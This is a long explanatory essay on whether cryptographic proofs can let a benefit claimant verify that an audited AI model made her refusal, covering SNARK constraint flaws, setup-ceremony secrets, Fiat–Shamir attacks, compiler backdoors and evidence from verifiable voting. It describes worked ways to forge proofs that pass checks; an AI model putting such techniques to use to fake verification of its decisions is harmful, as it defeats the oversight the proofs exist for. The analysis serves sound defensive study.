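Suppose the claimant has won the right to a proof of the decision in her own case. She installs the charity's app, scans the code on her letter, and sees the word "valid". Allen and colleagues attach two conditions to assurances of this kind: standard cryptographic assumptions must hold, and somebody must have constructed the program correctly. In practice, the claimant depends on at least seven things:

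1. The mathematical assumptions, such as that nobody can find two files with the same hash.
2. The design of the proof system.
3. The setup, which in some systems involves secret numbers that somebody must destroy.
4. The constraints, which are the equations into which programmers translate the formal statement.
5. The code of the checking program.
6. The compiler, the software that turned this code into an app.
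7. The phone.

### Missing constraints

Most of the known flaws are in the constraints. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 flaws reported in real SNARK systems between 2018 and 2024, drawn from audits, public disclosures and bug trackers.

| Part of the system | What it does | Flaws | Flaws that let false statements pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Express the statement as equations | 99 | 94 |
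| Proof software | Produces and checks proofs | 23 | 17 |
| Surrounding application | Supplies data to the checker and acts on the verdict | 13 | 11 |
| Constraint compiler | Translates the programmer's text into equations | 6 | 2 |
| Total | | 141 | 124 |

These counts partly reflect where people looked. Audits found 101 of the flaws, and researchers have studied the compilers and proof software much less.

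In 95 of the 99 constraint flaws, the programmers had made the constraints too loose. Suppose one step of the benefit model divides 38,500 by the scale of 256 and drops the remainder, which gives the claimant's fraud score in units of 1/256. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the constraint is 38,500 = 256q + r. The correct values are q = 150 and r = 100, so the score is about 0.59, below the department's limit of 0.7. But q = 200 and r = −12,700 also satisfy the equation, and they give a score of 0.78. A second constraint, that r must lie between 0 and 255, rules out these false values. If the programmers omit it, the department can prove a refusal that the audited model never produced.

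Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the omission. The department's software computes 150 and 100, so every honest proof passes. A false proof also passes because it satisfies every equation the programmer wrote, and zero knowledge hides the false values from everyone but the prover.

A flaw of this kind went unfixed for four years in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides payments and uses zero-knowledge proofs to enforce its rules. According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026), the constraints for Zcash's newest payment pool, Orchard, accepted false inputs to one multiplication. Anyone who noticed the flaw could have created unlimited counterfeit coins. The pool opened in May 2022, and the security company BlockSec (2026) notes that several audits missed the flaw. Taylor Hornby, a researcher hired to look for such flaws, found it on 29 May 2026 with help from Anthropic's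 Claude Opus 4.8, a model released the day before. Engineers deployed a fix on 1 June.

Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) quotes a Zcash developer who blamed the bug on "the handwritten rules, not … the underlying cryptography". The people who disclosed it thought it unlikely that anyone had exploited it, but Orchard's privacy means no cryptographic test can settle the question. ZEC's price fell by more than 40 per cent, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *ZEC crash* (2026).

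A similar discovery would cast doubt on years of the department's proofs. But the department could recover more easily than Zcash, because the commitment C would still fix the audited weights. If the department had kept the claimants' files, it could use the repaired constraints to prove every decision again, except any it had faked.

### Secrets left over from setup

Groth16, a widely used proof system from 2016, produces proofs of only 128 bytes, but someone must first generate its public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs of false statements. If the department ran this setup alone, the claimant would still have to trust the department.

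The usual solution is a ceremony in which many people contribute to the secret, which stays safe if at least one of them destroys their contribution. Suppose Ana multiplies the secret by 17, Ben by 42 and Chloe by 5, all modulo 101. The parameters contain the product only in a disguised form, which each person can multiply without learning the product. If Ben destroys his number, Ana and Chloe can combine theirs to get 85, but the secret could still be any number from 1 to 100. Real ceremonies use a modulus of about 77 digits, which leaves far too many possibilities to guess.

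Zcash's first ceremony, in 2016, had six participants. The Ethereum blockchain's ceremony, which opened to the public in 2023, received more than 140,000 contributions. Anyone can use the published record to check that the participants followed the prescribed steps, but there is no way to check that a participant destroyed her secret number. Someone who contributed needs to trust only her own conduct and equipment on this point.

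In Groth16, many projects can share a general first ceremony, but each new set of constraints needs its own second ceremony. The department could update the model's weights without another ceremony, because the weights are secret inputs to the same constraints. Changing the model's structure would require a new second ceremony.

zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, by a company that audits proof systems, describes two blockchain projects that left out the second ceremony. Their checkers worked normally on honest proofs but also accepted forgeries. In February 2026 an attacker used this to empty Veil, a pool for private payments, of about $5,000. Days later, well-meaning hackers found the same mistake in a lottery called Foom and moved about $1.4 million out before a thief could take it. Chaliasos and colleagues had found no publicly disclosed malicious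 attack on a SNARK system in 2024, and zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* calls Veil the first known case.

Any expert could have seen the mistake in the projects' published parameters. But zkSecurity notes that auditors often review the code without seeing the version that goes live, so the benefit model's auditors would need to examine the parameters inside the app that claimants download.

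Many newer systems need no secret setup, though their proofs are usually larger or slower to check. These systems can still have missing constraints, as Orchard's did. Some developers shorten the proofs by wrapping them in a Groth16 proof. The result then depends on a setup ceremony again, because a combination is only as trustworthy as its weakest part, as Chaliasos and colleagues point out.

### When the prover can predict the challenges

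The Fiat–Shamir hash, which supplies the challenges in a public proof, must include both the statement being proved and the prover's commitments. If programmers leave the decision y out of the hash, the department may be able to learn the challenges first and then choose a false y that fits them. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a family of flaws called Frozen Heart, which arose when programmers copied incomplete descriptions of the hash from the original papers. A Fiat–Shamir mistake also affected the proofs in a Swiss voting system. In June 2025 zkSecurity found another in software for confidential payments on the Solana blockchain, and the developers disabled the affected parts.

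Correct programming removes these flaws, but the Fiat–Shamir method itself can also fail. Its security proofs treat the hash function as a source of perfect randomness, although it is a short public program. In *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green warns that this idealisation can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure. Researchers had known since the early 2000s that the method could fail for protocols built specially to break it. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that it can also fail for a standard protocol. Whichever hash function the designers choose, there is a program about which a cheat can prove a false statement.

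This program computes the hash function as part of its own work, so it can predict the challenges. The three researchers also showed that for any program, there is another that gives the same output for every input but lets a cheat prove a false output. Testing the department's program on sample files would therefore not rule out such a trick, so experts have to read the constraints.

The result matters for AI because it applies to GKR, the layer-by-layer use of sumcheck that many neural-network provers rely on. An ordinary network doesn't need to compute a cryptographic hash, so a reviewer who finds one in the benefit model's published procedure f should be suspicious. This test doesn't help with proofs that check other proofs, such as those that ZK-DeepSeek merges in pairs, because checking a proof may require recomputing Fiat–Shamir hashes.

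In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier found the result exciting in theory but did not expect practical attacks, because the programs involved are still highly contrived. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a modified method that adds a computational puzzle to block such attacks, but they proved it secure only in another idealised model. For a fixed and published neural network, the risk of such an attack seems much smaller than the risk of a missing constraint. The risk of attack is larger when the prover may supply a program that nobody else has read.

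### Assumptions that may not last

Quantum computers may one day let people forge proofs based on elliptic curves. Proofs made before then could still be good evidence if a transparency log with quantum-resistant signatures recorded when they appeared.

Hash-based systems should avoid this danger, but many rely on other assumptions. To keep proofs short, some designers used an unproven conjecture about the codes these systems use to spread out data before hashing it. In November 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the strongest version of the conjecture and proposed a slightly weaker one. Designers can rely only on proven bounds instead, but this makes the proofs longer.

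A third family uses lattices, grids of points in many dimensions on which certain problems seem hard even for quantum computers. zkSecurity reviewed several public implementations of one such system, LaBRADOR, and reported in April 2026 that three were broken. In the worst case, soundness fell to a single bit, so each attempt to cheat had about an even chance of success. The programmers had picked settings that look reasonable because they work well in other lattice schemes. Switching to a newer system to guard against quantum computers can therefore add flaws that today's computers can exploit.

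### The program and the phone

The checking program is much shorter than the prover, but small mistakes in it can be serious. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reported in October that the company Succinct had repaired the checker for SP1, its system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. The flawed checker might approve an invalid computation if the data dimensions stated in a proof did not match the actual data. The mistake affected every release from 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 when users checked certain kinds of proof directly.

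The app also has to reject malformed inputs before it checks the proof. The numbers 7 and 108 are the same in arithmetic modulo 101, but they identify different decision letters in the log. If the app accepts numbers above 100, the department could use its proof for letter 7 as a proof for letter 108. Unchecked data of this general kind accounted for nine of the 13 flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues found in surrounding applications.

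Even if an app's source code is perfect, the compiler that builds the app can make it unsound. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door when it compiles the login program. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to that version. The programmer can then delete every trace from the source code, and each later version of the compiler will still contain them. A compiler altered in this way could make the charity's app display "valid" for any proof that contained a secret mark.

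Altered development tools have reached real users. In 2015, many developers in China used an unofficial copy of Apple's Xcode that inserted malicious code into their iPhone apps. The altered Xcode lacked Thompson's self-copying trick, but the developers' own source code looked clean.

Reproducible builds address part of this problem. If several groups can compile the published source into exactly the same file, they can expose a developer who publishes one program and distributes another. But if they all use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted app. To detect this, David A. Wheeler devised a test that rebuilds the compiler from its source by way of a second, independent compiler and compares the result with the original. By 2026 the free operating system Debian could reproduce most of its packages, so reproducible builds work at scale, although each app's developers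 still have to adopt them.

### How far the remedies have come

If several teams write checkers from the same published description, a cheater has to find a proof that fools all of them. This would help against mistakes like the one in SP1, but it would not have helped Zcash, because every checker would have used the same incomplete constraints. To guard against incomplete constraints, two teams have to write them separately, ideally for different proof systems, and the app has to require both proofs. Chaliasos and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are experimenting with this, sometimes using a TEE as the second check. It adds proving work, and a single disagreement could halt the system.

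Some blockchain projects limit the damage from undiscovered flaws by letting only approved parties submit proofs. This does not help the claimant, because the department is the approved party.

In formal verification, a researcher writes down what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input. In 2024 Azucena Garvía Bosshard, Jonathan Bootle and Christoph Sprenger published a machine-checked proof of the sumcheck protocol's soundness. The proof covers the mathematics but not any developer's code. In March 2025 zkSecurity introduced a language called clean, in which programmers write constraints together with machine-checked proofs that the constraints are correct. Routine use of formal verification was rare when Chaliasos and colleagues examined 75 audits. Only five had used tools designed for SNARKs, and no such tools existed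 for the surrounding applications.

Someone still has to describe correctly what the code should do, and users may think "verified" means more than the researchers proved. Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification*, found no studies of how formal verification affects how people use software. They warned developers to make clear that a verified product can still be vulnerable.

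Bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, and some pay as much as $500,000 for one. Blockchains also attract people looking for flaws, because a flaw may be worth millions. A benefit system holds no money that a forged proof could release to a stranger, so fewer people would look for flaws unless the government paid them. AI has made the search easier. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that zkSecurity's AI auditor found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, another system for proving program runs. zkSecurity's staff confirmed the flaw, and OpenVM's developers fixed it. A dishonest prover could run the same kind of search and would have no reason to report what it found.

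### What outside experts can examine

How much the claimant takes on one company's word depends largely on what the developers publish.

| What the verdict depends on | What outside experts can examine | What remains on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical assumptions | The published research | Nothing, though experts may all be wrong |
| Proof system | The design and its security proof, if published | The whole design, if the vendor keeps it secret |
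| Setup | The ceremony's public record | That at least one participant destroyed her number |
| Constraints | The equations, if published | Their correctness, if they are secret |
| Checker's code | The source, if published | Its behaviour, if the source is secret |
| Compiler | The source and independent rebuilds | The supplier's conduct, if the compiler is closed |
| Delivery of the app | Copies that different people received | That the app store sent this person the same file |
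| Phone | Some of its software | The maker's conduct, including that of its chip suppliers |

The department can remove several of these dependencies by buying only proof systems with published designs, constraints and checkers. If a system is undisclosed, as Attestable's was at its launch, the department would have to take the company's word that it is sound. A company can publish the design, constraints and checker without publishing the model's weights.

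The claimant can't inspect her phone, and a corrupted phone or app might show her a false result. But she can give the proof to other people, at a university or newspaper for example, whose computers come from different makers and whose results her phone can't change. They can check the proof without seeing her file, but they can't tell whether the commitment in the public statement matches her real file. She has to check that herself on a device she trusts, or show the file to someone who can.

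## How have voters fared with cryptographic checks?

A claimant who receives a cryptographic proof of the decision to refuse her claim is much like a voter who receives cryptographic evidence that officials counted her vote. Both can run a check, but very few can follow the mathematics behind it. Some voters have had such checks for over a decade, so elections offer the best evidence of what people do with them.

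### Checking a secret ballot

With a show of hands, anyone in the room can check the count. A secret ballot makes this harder, because a voter must be able to confirm that officials recorded her vote without being able to prove to anyone else how she voted. Otherwise someone could pay or threaten her to vote a certain way. End-to-end verifiable voting systems let each voter confirm that the system recorded her vote correctly, and let anyone use published data to confirm that the result follows from the recorded votes.

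Llewellyn, Schneider and colleagues (2013), in *Testing Voters’ Understanding of a Security Mechanism used in Verifiable Voting*, describe how this works on paper in a system called Prêt à Voter:

1. The left half of the ballot lists the candidates in an order that varies from ballot to ballot. The right half has the boxes to mark and an encrypted code for the order.
2. The voter marks a box, tears the ballot down the middle and shreds the half with the names.
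3. Officials scan the other half and return it to her as a receipt.
4. After the election, the system publishes all the receipts, and she confirms that hers is there unchanged.

If her ballot listed Clark, Adams and Baker in that order and she marked the second box, she voted for Adams. Her neighbour's receipt with a mark in the same place may record a vote for Baker.

A series of servers can shuffle and re-encrypt the votes so that the authorities can count them without linking them to the receipts. Each server publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the votes that came out are the ones that went in. The authorities then decrypt the shuffled votes and prove that they did so correctly. Anyone can check these proofs with software, as the charity would check the benefit department's proofs.

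A newer design, Selene, gives each voter a private tracking number after the count. She looks up the number in a public list and sees her vote beside it in plain words. If somebody is pressuring her, she can show them a false number that points to the vote they wanted.

### A court's objection to relying on experts

About two million Germans voted in the 2005 parliamentary election on machines from the Dutch company Nedap, which stored the votes only in electronic memory. Germany's national metrology institute had tested sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets. One of the two people who challenged the election argued that the public could not confirm that the machines in polling stations ran the same software as the tested samples. The benefit claimant has a similar doubt about whether the model in use is the one that was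 audited.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) held that using these machines had been unconstitutional. It ruled that when an election uses electronic voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The court based this rule on three constitutional principles. In a democracy, voters hand power to parliament, and their trust in the result is well founded only if they can see for themselves that the transfer was lawful. In a republic, elections concern all citizens, so monitoring them is also the citizens' task. The rule of law requires the state to exercise power where people can see it.

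The judges also reasoned that falsifying a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a very high risk of discovery, while a single software error or manipulation can affect every machine that runs the program and outsiders can hardly see it. The court therefore considered it insufficient for a machine to show the voter that it has registered her vote, or to print the totals.

The court also did not accept expert testing as a substitute for a check that citizens can make themselves, even when combined with secure storage and criminal penalties for fraud. It did not consider publishing the test reports or the source code an adequate substitute either. Only specialists can evaluate such documents, and the tests take place long before anyone votes.

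The court did not ban voting machines. It suggested that a machine could print a paper record for the voter to check before she casts her vote. Officials would keep this record for a recount. The court expressly left open whether other technical methods could meet the requirement. The election result stood because nothing indicated that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone could have manipulated them, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009) explains.

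Cryptographic voting falls within the question the court left open. Anyone can compare a receipt with a published list, and the proof of the count covers the actual votes, whereas the German tests covered sample machines. But only specialists can judge whether a valid proof rules out a false count, and the court made the same objection to published source code. Judging by the court's wording, a system with only cryptographic evidence would probably fail, while one that also kept paper ballots would probably pass.

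Estonia's Supreme Court ruled that the election service had acted unlawfully by failing to publish the voting system's source code before the official trial vote. The service had argued that releasing unfinished versions could cause confusion and damage the election's credibility. The court held that observers play an important part in ensuring that elections are democratic, even though they only watch.

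### Can voters carry out the checks?

Early laboratory results were poor. In *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems*, Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues (2014) asked people to vote with Helios, Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II and then verify their votes. Participants successfully cast only 58 per cent of the ballots. *From Error to Error*, a follow-up paper by Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, reports that participants failed to verify their votes 53 per cent of the time.

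Most of the errors had little to do with cryptography. The typical error with Helios was to encrypt the ballot and then not log in to cast it. With the other two systems, the most common error was failing to scan the completed ballot. People who didn't verify a vote most often hadn't cast one. If everyone who verified a vote had also cast one, about 81 per cent of those who managed to vote also managed to verify (47 out of 58).

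Acemyan and colleagues thought that designers could probably remove these errors. The same group later tested another cryptographic system, STAR-Vote, and called it empirically proven to be easy to use (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, 2022, *Summative Usability Assessments of STAR-Vote*). The poor results of 2014 are therefore a reason to test the claimants' app on ordinary people before its release, rather than to give up on such apps.

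### How many voters check?

Researchers ask people in laboratory studies to verify their votes, but in Estonia's binding elections the check is optional. After voting on a computer, a voter can scan a code on the screen with her phone, and an app shows whether her vote has reached the electronic ballot box and which choice it contains. She can check up to three times within 15 minutes, according to Европейская правда's *На парламентских выборах в Эстонии можно будет проголосовать и со смартфона* (2026). The check uses a second device because a corrupted computer could display one choice and send another.

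When Estonia introduced the check in 2013, voters verified 4,696 votes, or 3.43 per cent of those cast online, according to slides on the Council of Europe's website. Officials had expected 2 per cent. The share reached nearly 10 per cent in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest rate up to then, according to the state's information system authority (RIA's *I-voting*, 2025). In a public test of a mobile voting app in May 2025, 204 of 2,430 volunteers, or about 8 per cent, checked their test votes (ERR News' *Estonians worldwide test new mobile online voting app*). Online voting is common in Estonia, accounting for 270,818 of the 594,117 votes in the October 2025 local elections (Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025*, 2025).

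Even a low rate of checking can expose large-scale fraud. Suppose malicious software alters 50 votes, and each affected voter has a 10 per cent chance of checking. The chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. At the 2013 rate, it would be about 83 per cent. Voters who check therefore protect those who don't, as long as they notice and report a wrong choice and officials take the report seriously. However, someone who alters a single vote has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice even if 10 per cent of voters check.

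The check on the voter's phone shows only whether her vote was recorded correctly. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) reports that a 2024 review by a committee of the Estonian Academy of Sciences found six medium risks and no high or critical ones. Reducing those risks requires, among other things, making the voting protocol easier to audit and finding a way to verify that a mobile voting app is genuine.

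In October 2026 Estonia's electoral committee decided to let people vote by phone in the March 2027 parliamentary election. The Supreme Court annulled the decision in November, as LB.ua's *В Естонії суд скасував перше в історії країни голосування на виборах* (2026) reports. The judges objected that the state could not fully control the vote, because the rules of international technology companies, not Estonian law, govern apps on Android and iOS. They also saw a large risk that people would distribute copycat apps. Voters get the app for checking their votes from the same app stores, and claimants would probably get the charity's app there too.

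### What voters think the check is for

A voter can follow the instructions without understanding what the check establishes. Llewellyn and colleagues used a game to test whether people believed that a Prêt à Voter receipt kept their vote secret. Sixty people, most of them probably students, played in groups of twelve at the University of Surrey. In each round they voted in a made-up election and could earn £1 by publishing their receipts to the group. Everyone then guessed how each participant had voted. Each correct guess earned the guesser 50 pence and cost the voter 50 pence.

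Since a receipt reveals nothing about the vote, publishing was always the best choice. Participants published in 87 per cent of the 348 cases. Of the 60 participants, 37 published every time, two never did, and the other 21 published at least half the time. Llewellyn and colleagues conclude that most participants understood the mechanism. But publishing lost money only if it led at least three more people to guess correctly, so someone who thought receipts leaked a little could sensibly publish too. The game also tested only participants' understanding of secrecy, so they could play it perfectly without knowing how a receipt helps to show that the count is right.

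Voters seem to find that second idea harder. Zollinger, Distler and colleagues (2021), in *User Experience Design for E-Voting*, had 38 French participants vote in a mock national election with Selene on a phone and later look up their votes, and interviewed them after each stage. The instructions explained that the tracking number would let them verify that their vote was in the final count, but in the interviews they showed little understanding of verification and little concern about it. Half used a version that displayed the security steps as they happened. Most of this group didn't notice the extra information, and they rated the app's security only slightly higher than the others did. Zollinger and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Acemyan's group asked people to draw how the three laboratory systems worked. Many of them did not think these systems were more secure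 than ordinary paper voting.

In *Intelligo ut Confido*, Zollinger, Rønne and colleagues (2024) measured both understanding and trust. In their first pilot, none of the five participants watched the four-minute explanatory video or tried Selene's false tracking numbers, and all of them finished in under five minutes. For the main study, the researchers therefore had all 300 participants, who were in the UK, work through a tutorial before rating the system. A pretend vote buyer then offered participants 70 pence for a tracking number that pointed to the option they had opposed. The researchers assumed that those who understood the system would vote as they wished and send the buyer a false number.

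Participants gave the system low ratings for trust and usability, although half had said they were favourable to online voting and fewer than a tenth unfavourable. Those who understood the mechanism better tended to trust the system more. Understanding may have increased their trust, but people who already liked the system may also have paid more attention to the explanation. The false numbers may have reduced trust, because users can see from them that the app can display a vote that isn't theirs.

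Zollinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which people understood verification better after seeing a possible threat, such as a manipulated vote. This is encouraging for the benefit claimant, because a refusal gives her a stronger reason to concentrate than the £2.50 the participants received for 20 minutes' work.

### "Mathematics doesn't lie"

People who don't understand a check may still find its description reassuring. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people online what would make them more willing to use a password manager, a program that creates and stores passwords. To avoid the term "formal verification", the survey described the product as "mathematically correct", with features as trustworthy as a mathematical proof.

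| Description of the product | Share of people more willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the Password Manager Security Group | 76.5% |
| Comes with support materials | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

The researchers made up the Password Manager Security Group to see whether people would approve of anything that sounded good, and over three-quarters did. Most of the differences between the descriptions were not statistically significant, so the survey doesn't show that people value mathematical proof more than a certificate from an unknown body.

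Sixty-seven participants mentioned mathematics in explaining their answers, and one wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie". In a smaller, earlier study, ten people used a password manager with a green icon beside the features presented as verified. Six correctly identified the generator and the storage as verified, but three thought the whole product was.

The survey participants were young, averaging 26, and they reported what they would do rather than choosing a real product. The wording also told them that the features were trustworthy, so their approval is unsurprising. The reaction to the invented group is more worrying for the benefit system. If the department printed "mathematically verified" on its decision letters, the words would probably reassure many claimants even without a sound proof behind them.

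### A false count with a valid proof

Switzerland nearly relied on an unsound proof in a public election. Swiss Post and the company Scytl had built an internet voting system meant to provide "complete verifiability", and they gave outside researchers access to the code. In March 2019, Lewis, Pereira and Teague reported in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve* that an authority that shuffled the votes could change some of them and still produce a proof that passed verification.

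The flaw was in the commitments inside the proof. Normally the owner of a commitment can't change what it contains, but with this kind she can if she knows a secret number called a trapdoor. In a simplified version, the commitment to a number m with a random number r is m + 4r modulo 101, and the trapdoor is 4. Committing to 2 with r = 10 gives 42. Committing to 3 with r = 35 also gives 42, because 3 + 140 = 143 and 143 − 101 = 42. Anyone who knows the trapdoor can work out the second pair and later claim she had committed to 3. A real system hides the multiplier and must generate its parameters so that nobody knows it, but the Swiss code did not ensure this. A secret left over from a setup ceremony creates the same danger.

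To demonstrate the flaw, Lewis and colleagues published a proof for a shuffle in which the votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 came out as 2, 3, 3 and 7. The proof passed verification. Researchers also found a mistake in the Fiat–Shamir hash for the decryption proof. *How Not To Prove Your Election Outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) concludes that both of the system's checks, the voter's own and the public one, failed.

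No voter could have discovered the false shuffle by running the checker, because the checker accepted it. Cryptographers found the flaw by reading the code. The German court had a good point that publishing code doesn't enable ordinary citizens to check an election themselves. But publication still protected Swiss voters, because outside experts could look for flaws and announce what they found.

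Switzerland restarted its internet voting trials in 2023 with a Swiss Post system, according to PCtipp's *Estland führt Stimmabgabe per Smartphone ein* (2026). Researchers have machine-checked the security of the type of shuffle proof that system uses and extracted a separate program, which they used to check the system's proofs. The authorities have kept the trials small. For the national vote of 29 November 2026, they expected to admit about 222,000 people, nearly 4 per cent of the electorate.

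In a different kind of failure, officials in the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes in March 2026, so they could not count them. A proof can reveal that votes are missing from a count, but it can't recover them. The Federal Chancellery attributed the failure to the handling of an external component, not to the voting system itself. The canton suspended its trials until the end of the year. PCtipp treats the incident as a sign that electronic voting remains demanding.

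### From counting votes to judging a model

The claimant has an easier task than a voter in some respects. Votes have to stay secret to prevent vote buying, but she can show the proof and her letter to an adviser. She also has an obvious reason to check, because she has lost money. People the department wrongly paid have no such reason, so checks by claimants would mostly expose wrongful refusals.

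But a voter knows how she voted, so she can recognize an altered vote when she sees it. The claimant doesn't know what the audited model should have decided. She can confirm that the proof refers to her file and to the decision in her letter, but she has to rely on the proof for how the model got from one to the other.

Checking at Estonia's rate would also protect her less well than it protects an election. An election result stays right if a few altered votes go unnoticed, but a false refusal harms one person and will probably go unnoticed if only 10 per cent of claimants check. Publicly checkable proofs would partly help, because the charity could check all 1,000 of the department's daily proofs without waiting for anyone to ask. Each claimant would still have to confirm that the proof used her real file.

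Elections also have the advantage that everyone agrees what a correct count is, so a sound proof that officials counted the recorded votes correctly covers most of what the public wants to know about the count. People don't agree on what good conduct by a model is, as the competing formulas for fairness show.

The German court could also demand a check that requires no expert knowledge because paper voting provides one. People can watch a ballot box and count the papers in it. Nobody can check a large model this way. Running one 2,048-token file through a model with 13 billion weights takes about 27 trillion multiplications, and a person doing one a second would need more than 800,000 years to finish them.

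The court's rule rests on constitutional provisions about elections, so it doesn't apply directly to benefit decisions. If a legislature extended the rule to those decisions, the department would probably have to give up the large model or let an official decide disputed claims from scratch, with written reasons. The claimant could read and challenge those reasons without knowing any cryptography, though the official's decision wouldn't show whether the model works properly.

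## Can people justifiably trust a proof they do not understand?

The claimant who sees the word "valid" on her phone believes something she could not have worked out herself. She does the same when she takes a prescribed drug or drives across a bridge, so her belief is not unreasonable just because she does not understand the proof. But some advocates of cryptographic proofs go further and say that a proof removes the need for trust.

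### The advocates' argument

*Don't Trust When You Can Verify* (Ronis), a Wilson Center introduction for policymakers, describes zero-knowledge proofs as "replacing the need to trust with the ability to verify". *These researchers are terrified of A.I.* (Weiss, 2023) quotes two people who were building companies around such proofs. Daniel Shorr of Modulus Labs wrote in a note that "cryptography is the only mechanism for keeping these powerful algorithms accountable". Jason Morton, a mathematician, said that a proof shows everyone that "the model that they think is running is the one that's running". *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) similarly says that when a computation uses secret data, the party that receives the result "can be certain that the correct code was run against the correct data".

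The reasoning behind these statements has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof passes the check only if the claim is true.
2. Anyone can run the check.
3. Therefore, anyone can know that the claim is true without trusting the party that made it.

The argument is attractive because it does not depend on the prover's character. A minister who lies or a contractor who cuts corners still cannot make a false equation true. Some advocates qualify the argument. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist whom Weiss also interviewed, said that proofs were no panacea, and the article lists how a proof reaches a layperson among the unsolved problems.

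### What the claimant can check for herself

A sound proof system guarantees the formal statement, which the claimant can't read. She reads a sentence on a screen, such as "The audited model made this decision", which somebody has decided means the same as the formal statement. An early version of DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* opens with the logician J. Barkley Rosser questioning a similar step. When someone proposes a precise definition to replace a vague intuition, Rosser asks, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" No proof can show this, because the intuition is not mathematical.

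Ronis explains zero-knowledge proofs with *Where's Waldo?*, a children's book in which the reader searches crowded pictures for one man. To prove to a friend that you have found him without revealing where he is, you cover the page with a large sheet of cardboard so that only Waldo shows through a small hole. Your friend sees him and is convinced. But a cheat could cut Waldo out of another copy and tape him behind the hole, and the friend would see the same thing. A reader could easily follow the story and accept it without noticing that the friend also needs evidence that the right page is under the cardboard.

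Bamberger and colleagues require evidence of this kind in every legal use of a proof, because something other than the proof has to guarantee that the data in it are the objects in dispute. They suggest a published hash, a contract, an outside auditor, or a court order that carries a penalty for contempt. They therefore expect proofs to reduce the need for trust but not eliminate it.

Anyone can press a button to run the check, but few people can judge whether the result deserves belief. A fraudster could write an app that displays a green tick for every letter. The charity could rule out this crude trick by including a practice letter with an altered decision, which the claimant can watch the app reject. But she still wouldn't know whether someone with inside knowledge of a missing constraint could forge a proof that passes.

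Even so, she may not need to trust the department. She relies on the people who wrote and reviewed the app, the maker of her phone and several others. If none of them answers to the department, she no longer depends on its honesty about this one claim. She relies on these other people instead, and philosophers have long disagreed about when such reliance gives a person knowledge.

### The tick as an instrument reading

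In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, which took far more work than a mathematician could follow by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed what a proof was. Mathematicians can read a traditional proof from beginning to end, but here they had to accept a computer's result for part of the proof, so their belief rested partly on something like an experiment.

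Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. In his view, "by computer" has the same form as "Simon says", but the computer is acceptable because there is evidence that computers and programs of this kind are reliable.

On this account, a green tick is like a thermometer reading. A parent who knows no physics can reasonably believe that her child has a fever, because thermometers have a long record and she can compare hers with another. The claimant can compare her app with a second one, but she can't independently find out which model decided her claim. She therefore can't build up a record of the app's successes, and has to rely on people who have tried to make it fail.

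Tyler Burge argued in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that people are entitled to accept a claim that a rational source presents as true, provided they understand the claim and have no stronger reason to doubt it. They don't need evidence that the source is reliable. Burge extended this view to computers, which can pass on reasoning that people have built into them. On his view, a person could know a theorem from a computer's output in much the same way as from a mathematician's word.

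Burge's entitlement gives the claimant a weak starting point. She understands the sentence on the screen but not the formal statement behind it, and she has a reason for doubt because the department gains if she believes its proof. The entitlement would hardly support trusting an app from the department. It gives more support for trusting an app from a charity, until a newspaper reports that experts disagree about the app. She then needs evidence of reliability, which Tymoczko thought everyone needed from the start.

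James Fetzer objected to a different part of the chain in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that mathematics can establish facts about a program as an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn only from observation whether the machine behaves as the abstract description requires. In the benefit case, the soundness theorem is about an ideal verifier, but the tick appears on a phone that may have faulty memory or hostile software.

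Fetzer is right about the gap, but people can close much of it with little effort by checking the same proof file on computers from different makers. Repeating the check protects less against deliberate corruption of all the computers, and it doesn't protect against a mistake in the equations.

### Proof as a social process

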